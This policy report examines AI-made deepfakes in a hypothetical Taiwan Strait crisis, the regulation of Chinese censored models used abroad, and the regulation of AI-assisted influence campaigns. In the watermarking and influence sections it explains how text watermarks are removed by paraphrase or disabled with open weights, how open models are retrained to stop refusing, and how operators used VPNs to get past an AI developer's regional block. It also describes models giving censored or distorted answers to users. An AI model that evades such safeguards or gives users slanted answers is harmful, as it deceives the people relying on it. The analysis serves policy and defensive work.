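No publicly documented AI-made fake has changed a government's decision to attack, retaliate or put its nuclear forces on alert. Governments might keep such an episode secret, so this doesn't prove that none has occurred.

Older forms of false information have changed military decisions. In 1944, the Allies invented an army in south-east England, which helped keep German divisions near Calais after the landings in Normandy. In 1979, a false warning of a Soviet missile attack led the United States to send fighters into the air. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented story about an Israeli nuclear threat and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and the exchange ended there.

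Governments can also spread false stories themselves. In October 2022, Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. According to Drollette, the Ukrainian scholar Polina Sinovets argues that Putin wanted to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River. The United States, Britain and France rejected the accusation, and international inspectors visited the sites and found no sign of a dirty bomb.

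*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes a slower effect, in which disinformation from smaller wars erodes the trust that great powers need to communicate in a crisis. Its evidence includes a survey in which 75% of UN peacekeepers said disinformation affected their safety, but this result has little bearing on decisions in Washington or Beijing.

### A collision near Taiwan

Lin's essay includes a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The following example is a separate invention.

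Suppose that at 9 p.m. in Taipei and Beijing (8 a.m. in Washington), an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate collide in the Taiwan Strait. Several Chinese sailors are missing. Forty minutes later, an anonymous account posts a video in which the admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific orders strikes on missile bases in south-eastern China.

The president might see the video before his staff brief him, but Washington can expose the fake within minutes by calling the admiral. Meanwhile the Pentagon sends ships and aircraft to search for survivors and protect the damaged destroyer.

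Taiwan's government can't be sure so quickly whether the video is real. Its radars show no attack, and its officials check with Washington, but the video is already spreading among frightened citizens. By 10.30 p.m. the government has put its forces on higher alert in case China retaliates.

To officials in Beijing, the American aircraft and the Taiwanese alert both look like preparations for the attack in the video. An American denial doesn't help much, because a government planning a surprise attack would deny it too. Chinese officers can learn more by looking for what a real attack would require, such as bombers, tanker aircraft and unusual submarine movements.

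Suppose they put the chance of an attack at 2% after the collision. The approaching aircraft and the alert would appear in 90% of real attacks and 60% of false alarms, so observing them raises the estimate to about 3%. Bombers and tankers would be absent in 10% of real attacks and 90% of false alarms, so observing their absence lowers the estimate to about 0.3%. An officer who reports only the first observation makes an attack seem almost nine times as likely as it would if both were reported.

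By midnight, the most immediate danger is a local mistake. A Chinese captain who has heard about the video might fire on an American rescue aircraft. Beijing might also send missile launchers out of their garrisons as a precaution, and Washington could mistake this for preparation for an attack. A nuclear war would still require several more decisions, especially while China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. If China adopts a launch-on-warning policy, there will be less time to correct an error.

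### Whether Chinese censorship would calm the crisis

Chinese censors could delete the video and the angriest responses to it before many people saw them. Xi could then accept an explanation without seeming to give in to Washington.

In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss contrasts two crises. The Chinese government allowed protests in 1999 after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001 after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, killing its pilot. China released the American crew after 11 days. In June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed border, and 20 Indians died. China waited eight months to announce that four of its soldiers had died. Its silence probably made restraint easier, though no one can know what would have happened without it.

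But censorship can also protect a false story. If Beijing left the video online, censors might remove posts that questioned it, and public anger over the video could limit Xi's choices later. Genuine footage of the accident might not correct the story, because people who know how easy deepfakes are to make could dismiss it as another deepfake.

Officials could be misinformed too. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes a Chinese system in which information flows mainly downwards and only top leaders have much authority to make decisions. Senior officials receive internal reports that include foreign news, so they know more than the public. But the people who write those reports may hesitate to contradict what a leader seems to believe. Lower-ranking staff who rely on Chinese chatbots or search engines would find only what censorship filters let through.

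Censorship also makes Beijing's intentions harder to read. US officials know that Chinese censors can remove a video quickly. If one stayed up for two hours, they might conclude that Beijing was deliberately preparing the public for war, but the censors might just have been waiting for instructions.

In a collision like this one, censorship would more likely calm the crisis than worsen it, because Chinese leaders have their own radar and have kept public anger under control before. That holds only if they want to calm the crisis and learn early that the video is fake. If Xi believed the video at first, censorship would remove some of the evidence that could change his mind.

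### What hotlines and authentication could do

Washington and Beijing agreed on a presidential phone link in 1998 and a defence link in 2008, as Freeman and McFarland explain, although Dumbacher writes that they have no hotline. But getting Beijing to answer is difficult. Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days after the 1999 bombing, and in 2001 China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. In the Taiwan example, a 12-hour wait would last until nine the next morning.

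Freeman and McFarland think Chinese leaders regard hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which encourage the United States to operate dangerously close to China. Chinese officials also avoid speaking to Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response. But in the autumn of 2020, when China feared that Trump might start a crisis before the election, America's top general reached his Chinese counterpart and reassured him. So China might answer a call if it feared an attack, as it would in this example.

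A text line could make answering easier. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a system that lets an official confirm receipt of a message without formally replying, so Washington would at least know that its explanation had arrived.

The Chinese and US armed forces are discussing how to improve crisis communication. At the September 2026 summit, they agreed to conclude a memorandum on the subject "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officials discussed additional channels on 2 and 3 November, but neither it nor Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) mentions a signed memorandum. Later that month,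 the two sides reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Those rules could help prevent a collision.

Digital signatures can help expose some fakes. A government can sign its official videos with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a video came from that government and that nobody has altered it. This would help people recognise a fake surrender speech, because it would lack a valid signature. It would do little against the video of the admiral, since a genuine secret order wouldn't carry a public signature either.

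In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) recommends institutional safeguards against deepfakes rather than digital ones. In the Taiwan example, officers on both sides could get to know each other before a crisis and agree on how to handle a suspicious recording. Washington could also announce the routes of its rescue aircraft, keep its bombers on the ground and invite Chinese ships to join the search. Chinese radar operators could then check whether the Americans were doing what they had promised.

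## Regulating the use of censored models outside China

A company in Europe or America can download a model trained to satisfy Chinese censors and build a product on it without telling customers. Since January 2025, governments have responded to Chinese models with bans, contract terms, privacy orders and published tests. Most of these measures protect data and government networks, and few deal with distorted answers.

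### Who suffers the harm and who answers for it

A censored model most directly harms people who ask a question and don't notice that the answer is incomplete or false. Someone who opens DeepSeek's app has at least chosen a Chinese product, but a customer who talks to an online shop's assistant usually doesn't know which model it runs on. Many distorted answers are about Uyghurs and Taiwanese people, who may never see them. A single distorted answer seldom does enough damage for anyone to sue. The law can handle a leak of personal data more easily, because the victims are identifiable and a regulator is responsible for acting.

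Courts cannot recall model weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. The House Committee on Homeland Security warns that a company can adapt and rename a model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. Such adaptation is already common. According to Colville and colleagues, 39% of the new retrained models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025 were based on Alibaba's Qwen. But courts can still enforce the law against a company that offers a product to the public, since it has an address, customers and contracts.

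The U.S. Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company, so listing a Chinese developer does less to block American access to its models than it may seem to. Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the department considered listing several Chinese laboratories, and describes this as a way to block American access to their technology. As of October 2026, the department had not listed Chinese open-weight developers over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

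### Bans on government devices

The quickest response was to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Texas did so in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Virginia's order covers state devices, contractors using state equipment, and anyone on a state wireless network, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). New York, unusually, cited foreign "surveillance and censorship" as its concern, in a passage quoted by LexBlog.

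Other countries acted in the same weeks. Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government agencies. Australia's Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services". South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek over data collection, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT on office devices, since either could expose confidential documents.

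Virginia's rule bars state officials from opening DeepSeek's app at work but lets them use a travel website whose assistant runs on Qwen. A pending US Senate bill, S. 765, has a similar gap. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, so a product that an American company builds on DeepSeek's weights appears to fall outside the bill.

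### Procurement rules

A newer federal order covers such products. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 grew out of a ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. It created a council that recommends removing risky suppliers, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can then issue an order for civilian agencies, and the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence can do so for their own systems.

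DHS used this power against DeepSeek in an order dated 24 July 2026, which it published on 20 October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period ran from the order's date, it ended four weeks before DHS published the order.

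The department's reasons were that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that the app collects personal data, and that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's account does not list censorship among them. The order also names only DeepSeek. In September Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed federal regulations. The order would not affect that use, although a distorted answer could mislead citizens about their own government's rules. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all models from "foreign adversary" countries from federal systems. Congress had not passed it by 19 October, when its sponsor again called for it in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

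The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, sets requirements for models' answers. Its new contract clause took effect on 19 October and applies when an agency buys a language model or a product that substantially depends on one (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective on factual questions. The government may test it for bias and truthfulness and suspend its use at any time (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias.

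If a contractor sold an agency a research assistant built on Qwen, and the assistant denied that Taiwan elects its own government, the agency could test and suspend it under the clause, whether the bias came from Alibaba or the contractor. Contractors need not pass the clause's terms on foreign control to suppliers that publish their models' training data and code, but this exemption does not cover open-weight models such as Qwen. An Nvidia executive objected to an earlier draft, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That principle is sensible for protecting secrets, but it does not protect against bias, which a model keeps even on a secure government server.

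### Orders against an app

Privacy regulators have forced more changes at DeepSeek than most other authorities have. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, after it claimed that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek had not shown that the data it sent to China was protected as European law requires.

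The South Korean case shows the limits of regulating censored models through privacy law. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's urging. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' information, including the text of their prompts, to a company in China without their consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores in late April. The regulator had done its job, but nobody had required DeepSeek to change its answers to political questions. The privacy concern also did not apply to people who ran the downloaded model on their own computers, because they sent DeepSeek no data.

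India's minister for electronics announced in January 2025 that Indian servers would host DeepSeek. Local hosting can keep Indians' data in India, but it does not change how the model was trained. It also lets others add their own restrictions. Colville and colleagues mention Indian products built on DeepSeek that refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

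Consumer law addresses false answers more directly. Italy's competition authority investigated DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its model could invent facts, and closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings. Readers still wouldn't learn from a general warning about errors that the errors on some subjects consistently favour one government.

### What the EU AI Act requires

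The European Union's AI Act puts different duties on developers of general-purpose models and on companies that use them. Since August 2025, developers have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on the model. Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". None of these rules requires a model to give politically balanced answers.

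The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 27 billion parameters, trained on the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen3, would fall below the threshold at about 5.8 × 10^24. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce serious risks to society, and the Commission's voluntary code of practice lists "harmful manipulation" among these risks. A regulator might have difficulty applying that category to state censorship, because the Act ties systemic risk to advanced capabilities, which a model doesn't need in order to repeat propaganda.

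Colville and colleagues describe a gap in the Act's transparency rules, which give customers a right to know that they are talking to an AI system but not which model it uses. A developer anywhere in the world could adapt DeepSeek, give it a new name and put it on Hugging Face. A European company could then offer it to the public without mentioning DeepSeek, possibly even for a use the Act classes as high-risk.

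They also argue that the Act discourages companies from removing the bias, because a company that substantially retrains a model can take on a developer's heavier duties. This seems unlikely to matter for most products. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Retraining the 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would use about three millionths of the original computation. The concern is stronger for high-risk uses such as hiring, where a company that substantially changes a system can become responsible as its provider.

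### Naming the model underneath

Colville and colleagues propose requiring companies to display prominently which third-party model a product uses. They say this would add no financial burden, which is nearly true for a company that downloads a well-known model, but less so for one that buys software from a supplier, which may have bought it from another supplier. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell people that a product uses generative AI, but has no comparable requirement to name the model.

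US Treasury and White House officials have discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). They want to discourage use of the models without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. In mid-November, it was unclear whether they would propose a formal rule. Airbnb is the obvious test case because its customer service agent uses Qwen. The company told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that American providers host the few Chinese ones. The House committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

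Few travellers would read such a notice, but journalists, researchers and business customers could use it to decide which products to test. The notice would be a poor guide to bias by itself. CTGT's experiment suggests that a product can use a model distilled from DeepSeek without keeping DeepSeek's answers on Xinjiang. France's Mistral Medium, which denied in Chinese that the Xinjiang camps existed, would carry no notice. The notice would be more useful if the company also stated whether it had changed the model and how it had tested the result.

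### Official tests and rival models

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". CAISI's scores for DeepSeek and Kimi are the main result. The scores create no legal duty, but agencies and companies can use them when choosing a model. Taiwan's National Security Bureau published a similar warning in November 2025 after examining five Chinese chatbots. It objected to the personal data they collected and to their political answers, including claims that China's central government governs Taiwan.

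Such warnings don't restrict anyone's choice, and a company can challenge them by publishing better evidence. But they go out of date with each new model release, and a government that tested only Chinese models would not help its citizens judge whether the alternatives were better.

Governments can also make the alternatives cheaper. The Action Plan encourages American open-weight models, and the House report calls for a national initiative to build them. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance companies want. Reuters lists three American models: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. American models aren't necessarily balanced, as one Nemotron model's results on Aleph Alpha's benchmark show. Colville and colleagues suggest that the EU let developers use its free public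 computing centres to retrain Chinese models thoroughly and publish the results. This would probably cost much less than training a new model, and everyone who uses the weights would benefit.

### The free speech objection

American law protects the right to receive foreign propaganda as well as the right to speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it (*Lamont v. Postmaster General*). Americans therefore have a strong claim to a right to read what Alibaba's model Qwen writes about Taiwan, even though Alibaba has no constitutional right to address them from China.

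When the Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, it relied on the app's collection of data from 170 million Americans and did not decide whether fear of Chinese manipulation would have been enough. A downloaded model that runs on an American server sends China no data, so a ban on Chinese models would have to rest instead on the security of the software or the content of its answers. The security argument may succeed for hospitals or power grids, but a ban based on content would face the same problem the post office did.

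Disclosure requirements have a better chance in court. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed the government to label certain foreign films "political propaganda", because people could still watch them (*Meese v. Keene*). Courts have also not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to decide at an early stage of a case that it does. European law gives governments more room to regulate. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers", but the EU's General Court upheld a ban on the Russian broadcaster RT France in 2022. The EU justified that ban by citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which is much more serious than bias in a shopping assistant.

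### Who would decide what counts as bias

A government with the power to punish biased models could use that power against any developer. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. The GSA's earlier drafts banned "partisan or ideological judgments". The agency removed that wording after industry objected, but kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses.

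Supply-chain law poses the same danger. A federal appeals court has backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic, an American company, under a broad reading of the act that DHS used against DeepSeek. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will become more careful about publicly airing disputes with the Pentagon.

Supporters of regulation can reply that a rule need not mention China or ideology. Regulators could ask every model the same factual questions, such as whether a named minister lost his post. This works for outright falsehoods but works badly for omission and slanted framing, on which even Yang and colleagues' three experts often disagreed. A court could hardly fine a company over a judgment that specialists can't make consistently. This is a good reason to limit penalties to false statements that cause damage, and to rely on disclosure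 and testing for the rest.

### Whether users accept the bias for the price

Many companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that restrictions would expose weaknesses in American AI without stopping China's progress. The claim about American weaknesses is plausible, since a ban would raise costs for American start-ups that can't find an equivalent model at the same price.

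When a company saves money by using a censored model, the distorted answers usually go to other people, such as its customers. Suppose a firm handles a million customer chats a year and saves two cents on each, or €20,000 in total, by using a Chinese model. If one chat in 10,000 touches on a subject that China censors, and the model distorts half of those answers, it misleads 50 customers who never agreed to that trade-off. The firm could pass all 100 such questions to its staff for €5 each, which would cost €500, a small part of the saving.

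A help desk that uses a censored model can hand political questions over to people, so a ban seems excessive there and a duty of care seems easy to meet. Political questions are too common for this to work with a general chatbot or a tool that summarises news, so the company would have to retrain the model or choose another.

### A help desk built on Qwen

Suppose a travel agency in the Netherlands runs a Qwen-based assistant on its own servers. A customer with a single-entry Chinese visa asks whether he can fly from Shanghai to Taipei and back. The assistant replies that his visa covers the trip because Taiwan is a province of China and the trip is domestic. He buys the tickets. But Taiwan runs its own border controls, so once he leaves the mainland for Taiwan, his single entry is used up and he can't board the flight back. Another customer asks about Taiwan's history and is told only that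 the island "has belonged to China since ancient times".

| Rule | False visa answer | One-sided history |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: tell customers they are talking to AI | Doesn't catch it | Doesn't catch it |
| AI Act: Alibaba's duties as developer | Don't catch it | Don't catch it |
| Data protection law | Doesn't catch it | Doesn't catch it |
| Bans on government devices | Don't apply to the agency | Don't apply to the agency |
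| Consumer and contract law | Probably catches it | Probably doesn't |
| Proposed duty to name the model | Reveals Qwen, corrects nothing | Reveals Qwen, corrects nothing |

The false visa answer falls under ordinary law that predates chatbots. EU law forbids traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect what they buy, and the customer bought tickets because of the answer. He could also claim his costs from the agency. In a similar case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would not help the customer because they don't compensate purely financial losses.

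No rule in the table clearly applies to the one-sided history, because the customer lost no money and the agency made him no promises about history. If a Dutch city ran the same assistant for its residents, it could require accuracy in the contract, as the GSA has done, and stop using a model that failed to meet the requirement. A private agency has to look for the problem itself. Before customers use the assistant, the agency could test it with a few dozen questions about Taiwan, asking each one several times in every language those customers use.

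## Regulating influence campaigns that use AI

Most operators of Chinese influence campaigns work in China, beyond the reach of foreign courts. Other governments therefore mainly regulate the developers whose models generate the posts and the platforms that carry them. They can also help readers judge what they see, or act against the Chinese state.

### Developers' rules, bans and reports

OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but the operators it caught in 2026 used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach them. OpenAI banned their accounts and published a report on their work. A ban does little to hinder an operator, who can open another account. The report is more useful because platforms and researchers can search for the hashtags and images it describes.

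Such reports are voluntary. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) urges AI and social media companies to publish them regularly and to include the scale of each campaign. A law could require this and also make developers warn platforms where a campaign is active. But developers find these campaigns by examining what users type, and a dissident drafting anonymous posts may look much like a campaign operator posing as a dissident.

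None of this binds people who run open-weight models on their own machines. No provider can close their accounts or see their prompts, and they can retrain a model until it stops refusing. A licence may forbid deception, but the licensor would have to find out who broke it before enforcing it. Stricter rules for future releases wouldn't help much, because the models people already have can easily write a 30-word comment about electricity bills. Governments can still regulate companies that host open models for customers, though the Chinese police teams in OpenAI's February report apparently ran their models on their own computers.

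### How labels and hidden marks work

A visible label is a caption, icon or spoken notice identifying content as AI-made. Anyone can crop it out of a picture. Hidden marks are for software to read. The simplest is metadata, a record in the file that names the tool used to make it. Developers can digitally sign this record, but someone can still delete it. Screenshots don't copy the metadata, and many platforms remove it from uploads. A watermark is part of the content, such as a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels. It can survive a screenshot, but passing the image through another AI model may destroy it.

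Short texts are especially hard to watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes software that sorts the possible next words into a "green" and a "red" list at each step and makes the model more likely to choose green words. If the lists are equal in size, people who don't know them choose green words about half the time. If a watermarked model does so 70% of the time, a 200-word text will contain about 140 green words, which a human writer would reach by chance less than once in ten million texts.

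A watermarked comment of 30 words will contain about 21 green words, which are the words the watermark makes the model favor. A detector that flags comments with at least 21 green words would wrongly flag about 21,000 of every million human comments and miss about four in ten of the watermarked ones. Campaign operators mostly order short comments. They can also remove a text watermark by having a second model paraphrase or translate the comment.

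Someone with a model's weights can usually switch off the watermarking software, so content without a watermark may still be AI-generated. Labels can even mislead readers who expect them. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that attaching warnings to some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without one.

### China's labelling rules

China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require AI services to keep the visible label on files that users download or copy, and to put the hidden one in the metadata. Zhipu's Qingyan chatbot, for example, adds a disclaimer to copied text, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

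The rules also cover the later stages of distribution. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) says users must declare AI content when they post it and app stores must check developers' labelling. Platforms must verify and preserve the labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* adds that nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

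Requiring platforms to check for hidden marks closes a gap that labelling by developers alone would leave. But a user may request a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record of the user for at least six months. The metadata also includes the service's name and a reference number for the content. These records could help police trace a fraudster, or the author of a satirical video about Xi. They do little to protect foreigners from Chinese influence campaigns, because the operators post on platforms such as X, which China blocks and doesn't supervise.

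### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, "providers", who develop AI systems, must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. This also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. "Deployers", who use AI professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. Fines for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

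A voluntary code of practice calls for providers to combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). If a screenshot removes the metadata, the watermark may remain.

The exemptions from labelling are wide. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal, unpaid purposes isn't a deployer, so they don't have to label it. A cartoon that nobody would mistake for reality isn't a deepfake. Text needs no label if someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either a qualified person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, or an editor controls it. Newspapers need this exemption, but a content farm might claim it too.

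An operator paid to post for European audiences would probably count as a deployer under the EU AI Act, even if he worked in China. But operators who hide their employer are unlikely to disclose that they used AI. Article 50 of the Act should work better on large developers, which could lose European business, and on advertisers and publishers that want to obey the law.

### What platforms must do

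The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts the heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must consider fake accounts and automated use. Independent auditors check compliance, approved researchers can request data, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't make false statements illegal. When a platform removes a post, it must generally give the user a reason and a way to appeal.

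These duties are well suited to tackling hidden networks, but the main cases so far have concerned other problems. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for paid check marks that could mislead users about who was behind an account, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns scam advertisements. The case closest to a hidden network is an investigation of TikTok that the Commission opened in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election over an alleged coordinated campaign.

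Some of the national regulators that share this work aren't ready for it. Before Spain's election on 29 November 2026, the national regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026). Claims of electoral fraud made up a quarter of the disinformation that Spanish fact-checkers debunked.

Meta and X also show readers Community Notes, in which volunteers add corrections or context to posts. EU DisinfoLab cites a count in which notes appeared on 3% of flagged posts on Instagram and 20.5% on X. It also cites a study in which repeat offenders posted more after a correction. Professional operators would presumably do the same.

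### Foreign-agent laws, sanctions and exposure

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register and label their material. It prohibits them from concealing that work but does not restrict the opinions they express. Prosecutors can use it against a secretly paid influencer in Ohio but not against an office in China. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Britain opened its own register that July, with a stricter tier that covered Russia and Iran but not China.

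Such laws are also easy to abuse. In 2024 Georgia required media and civil groups that received more than a fifth of their funding from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Critics saw the requirement as a way to discredit the government's opponents.

Sanctions work best against organisations with a fixed name. EU DisinfoLab reports that France's media regulator, Arcom, has formally ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block the accounts of EU-sanctioned Russian media. A hidden network can come back under new names, but governments can at least expose the people behind it. In 2023 the United States charged 34 Chinese police officers with using fake accounts to harass dissidents. The officers are unlikely ever to stand trial, but the charges put their methods on record.

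Armed forces can also disrupt a campaign. CNN (2026) reported that American military hackers had targeted the servers of Russian propaganda companies before the 2024 election. A source said this slowed the Russians down, though they kept producing material until election day.

### The American retreat

Since 2025 the Trump administration has closed or shrunk the main federal units that tracked foreign influence, some of which were created during Trump's first term.

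| Unit | Main work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | About 30 people investigated campaigns and passed leads to platforms | Closed in February 2025 |
| Election and disinformation teams at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Warned local election offices | Staff put on leave or reassigned from February 2025 |
| State Department office known as R/FIMI, successor to the Global Engagement Center | Exposed foreign propaganda | Closed in April 2025 |
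| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the director of national intelligence | Combined intelligence and supported public warnings | Cut back from August 2025, with its work moved elsewhere |

The administration mainly argues that these units censored Americans. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said R/FIMI had "silenced and censored the voices of Americans" at a cost of more than $50 million a year, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, made a similar charge against the Foreign Malign Influence Center and called its work redundant. Bondi's order on the FBI task force, quoted by NPR (2025), cited "more pressing priorities" and the risk of "weaponization".

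Rubio gave no evidence for his charge, as Security Management's *Trump Administration Shuts Down U.S. Office Tracking and Reporting Foreign Disinformation* notes. The concern has some basis, though. The Global Engagement Center had funded the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that separately rated American conservative news sites as risky for advertisers. CISA had sent platforms examples of false posts about voting, at the urging of election officials from both parties. A company may take a government request as an order. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to such contacts because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the contacts were lawful.

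The case against the Foreign Malign Influence Center is weaker. Just Security points out that the Center did not recommend censoring specific sources or tell citizens what to believe. Former officials told CNN that the government could have reduced the programmes instead of abruptly cancelling them. The government could also have barred agencies from asking platforms to remove Americans' posts while keeping the analysts who trace foreign networks.

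By November 2026, channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress and plan close oversight of the CISA cuts, according to Starks's *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (2026).

The cuts may have done little damage so far, since the known Chinese campaigns in the United States reached few people. But Oxford Analytica warns that a single false story that spreads widely could do considerable harm. Fewer people are now investigating, so a lack of new discoveries is also less reassuring than it was. Britain, by contrast, launched a National Centre for Information Defence in September 2026.

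### The data-centre campaign as a test

The Chinese campaign "Data Center Bandwagon", which blamed AI data centres for Americans' electricity bills, is a useful test case for regulation because it often linked to genuine news.

| Instrument | Likely result |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on users in China | Missed it, because the operators used VPNs |
| ChatGPT's refusals | Stopped insults against a dissident but not the data-centre posts |
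| OpenAI's bans and report | Interrupted and exposed it |
| AI labels and hidden marks | Would mostly miss short comments and obvious cartoons |
| A ban on false statements | Would miss it where the statements were true |
| Platform rules against fake accounts | Could stop it, if the platform found the network |
| Digital Services Act | Would probably miss it, since it targeted Americans and had few readers |
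| Foreign-agent law | Would miss operators working in China |
| Sanctions | Could punish the company, once someone had identified it |

If the operators had run Qwen on their own computers, the platform would have had to find them by their behaviour. The operators had prepared for that kind of detection. One of their reports recommended building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity.

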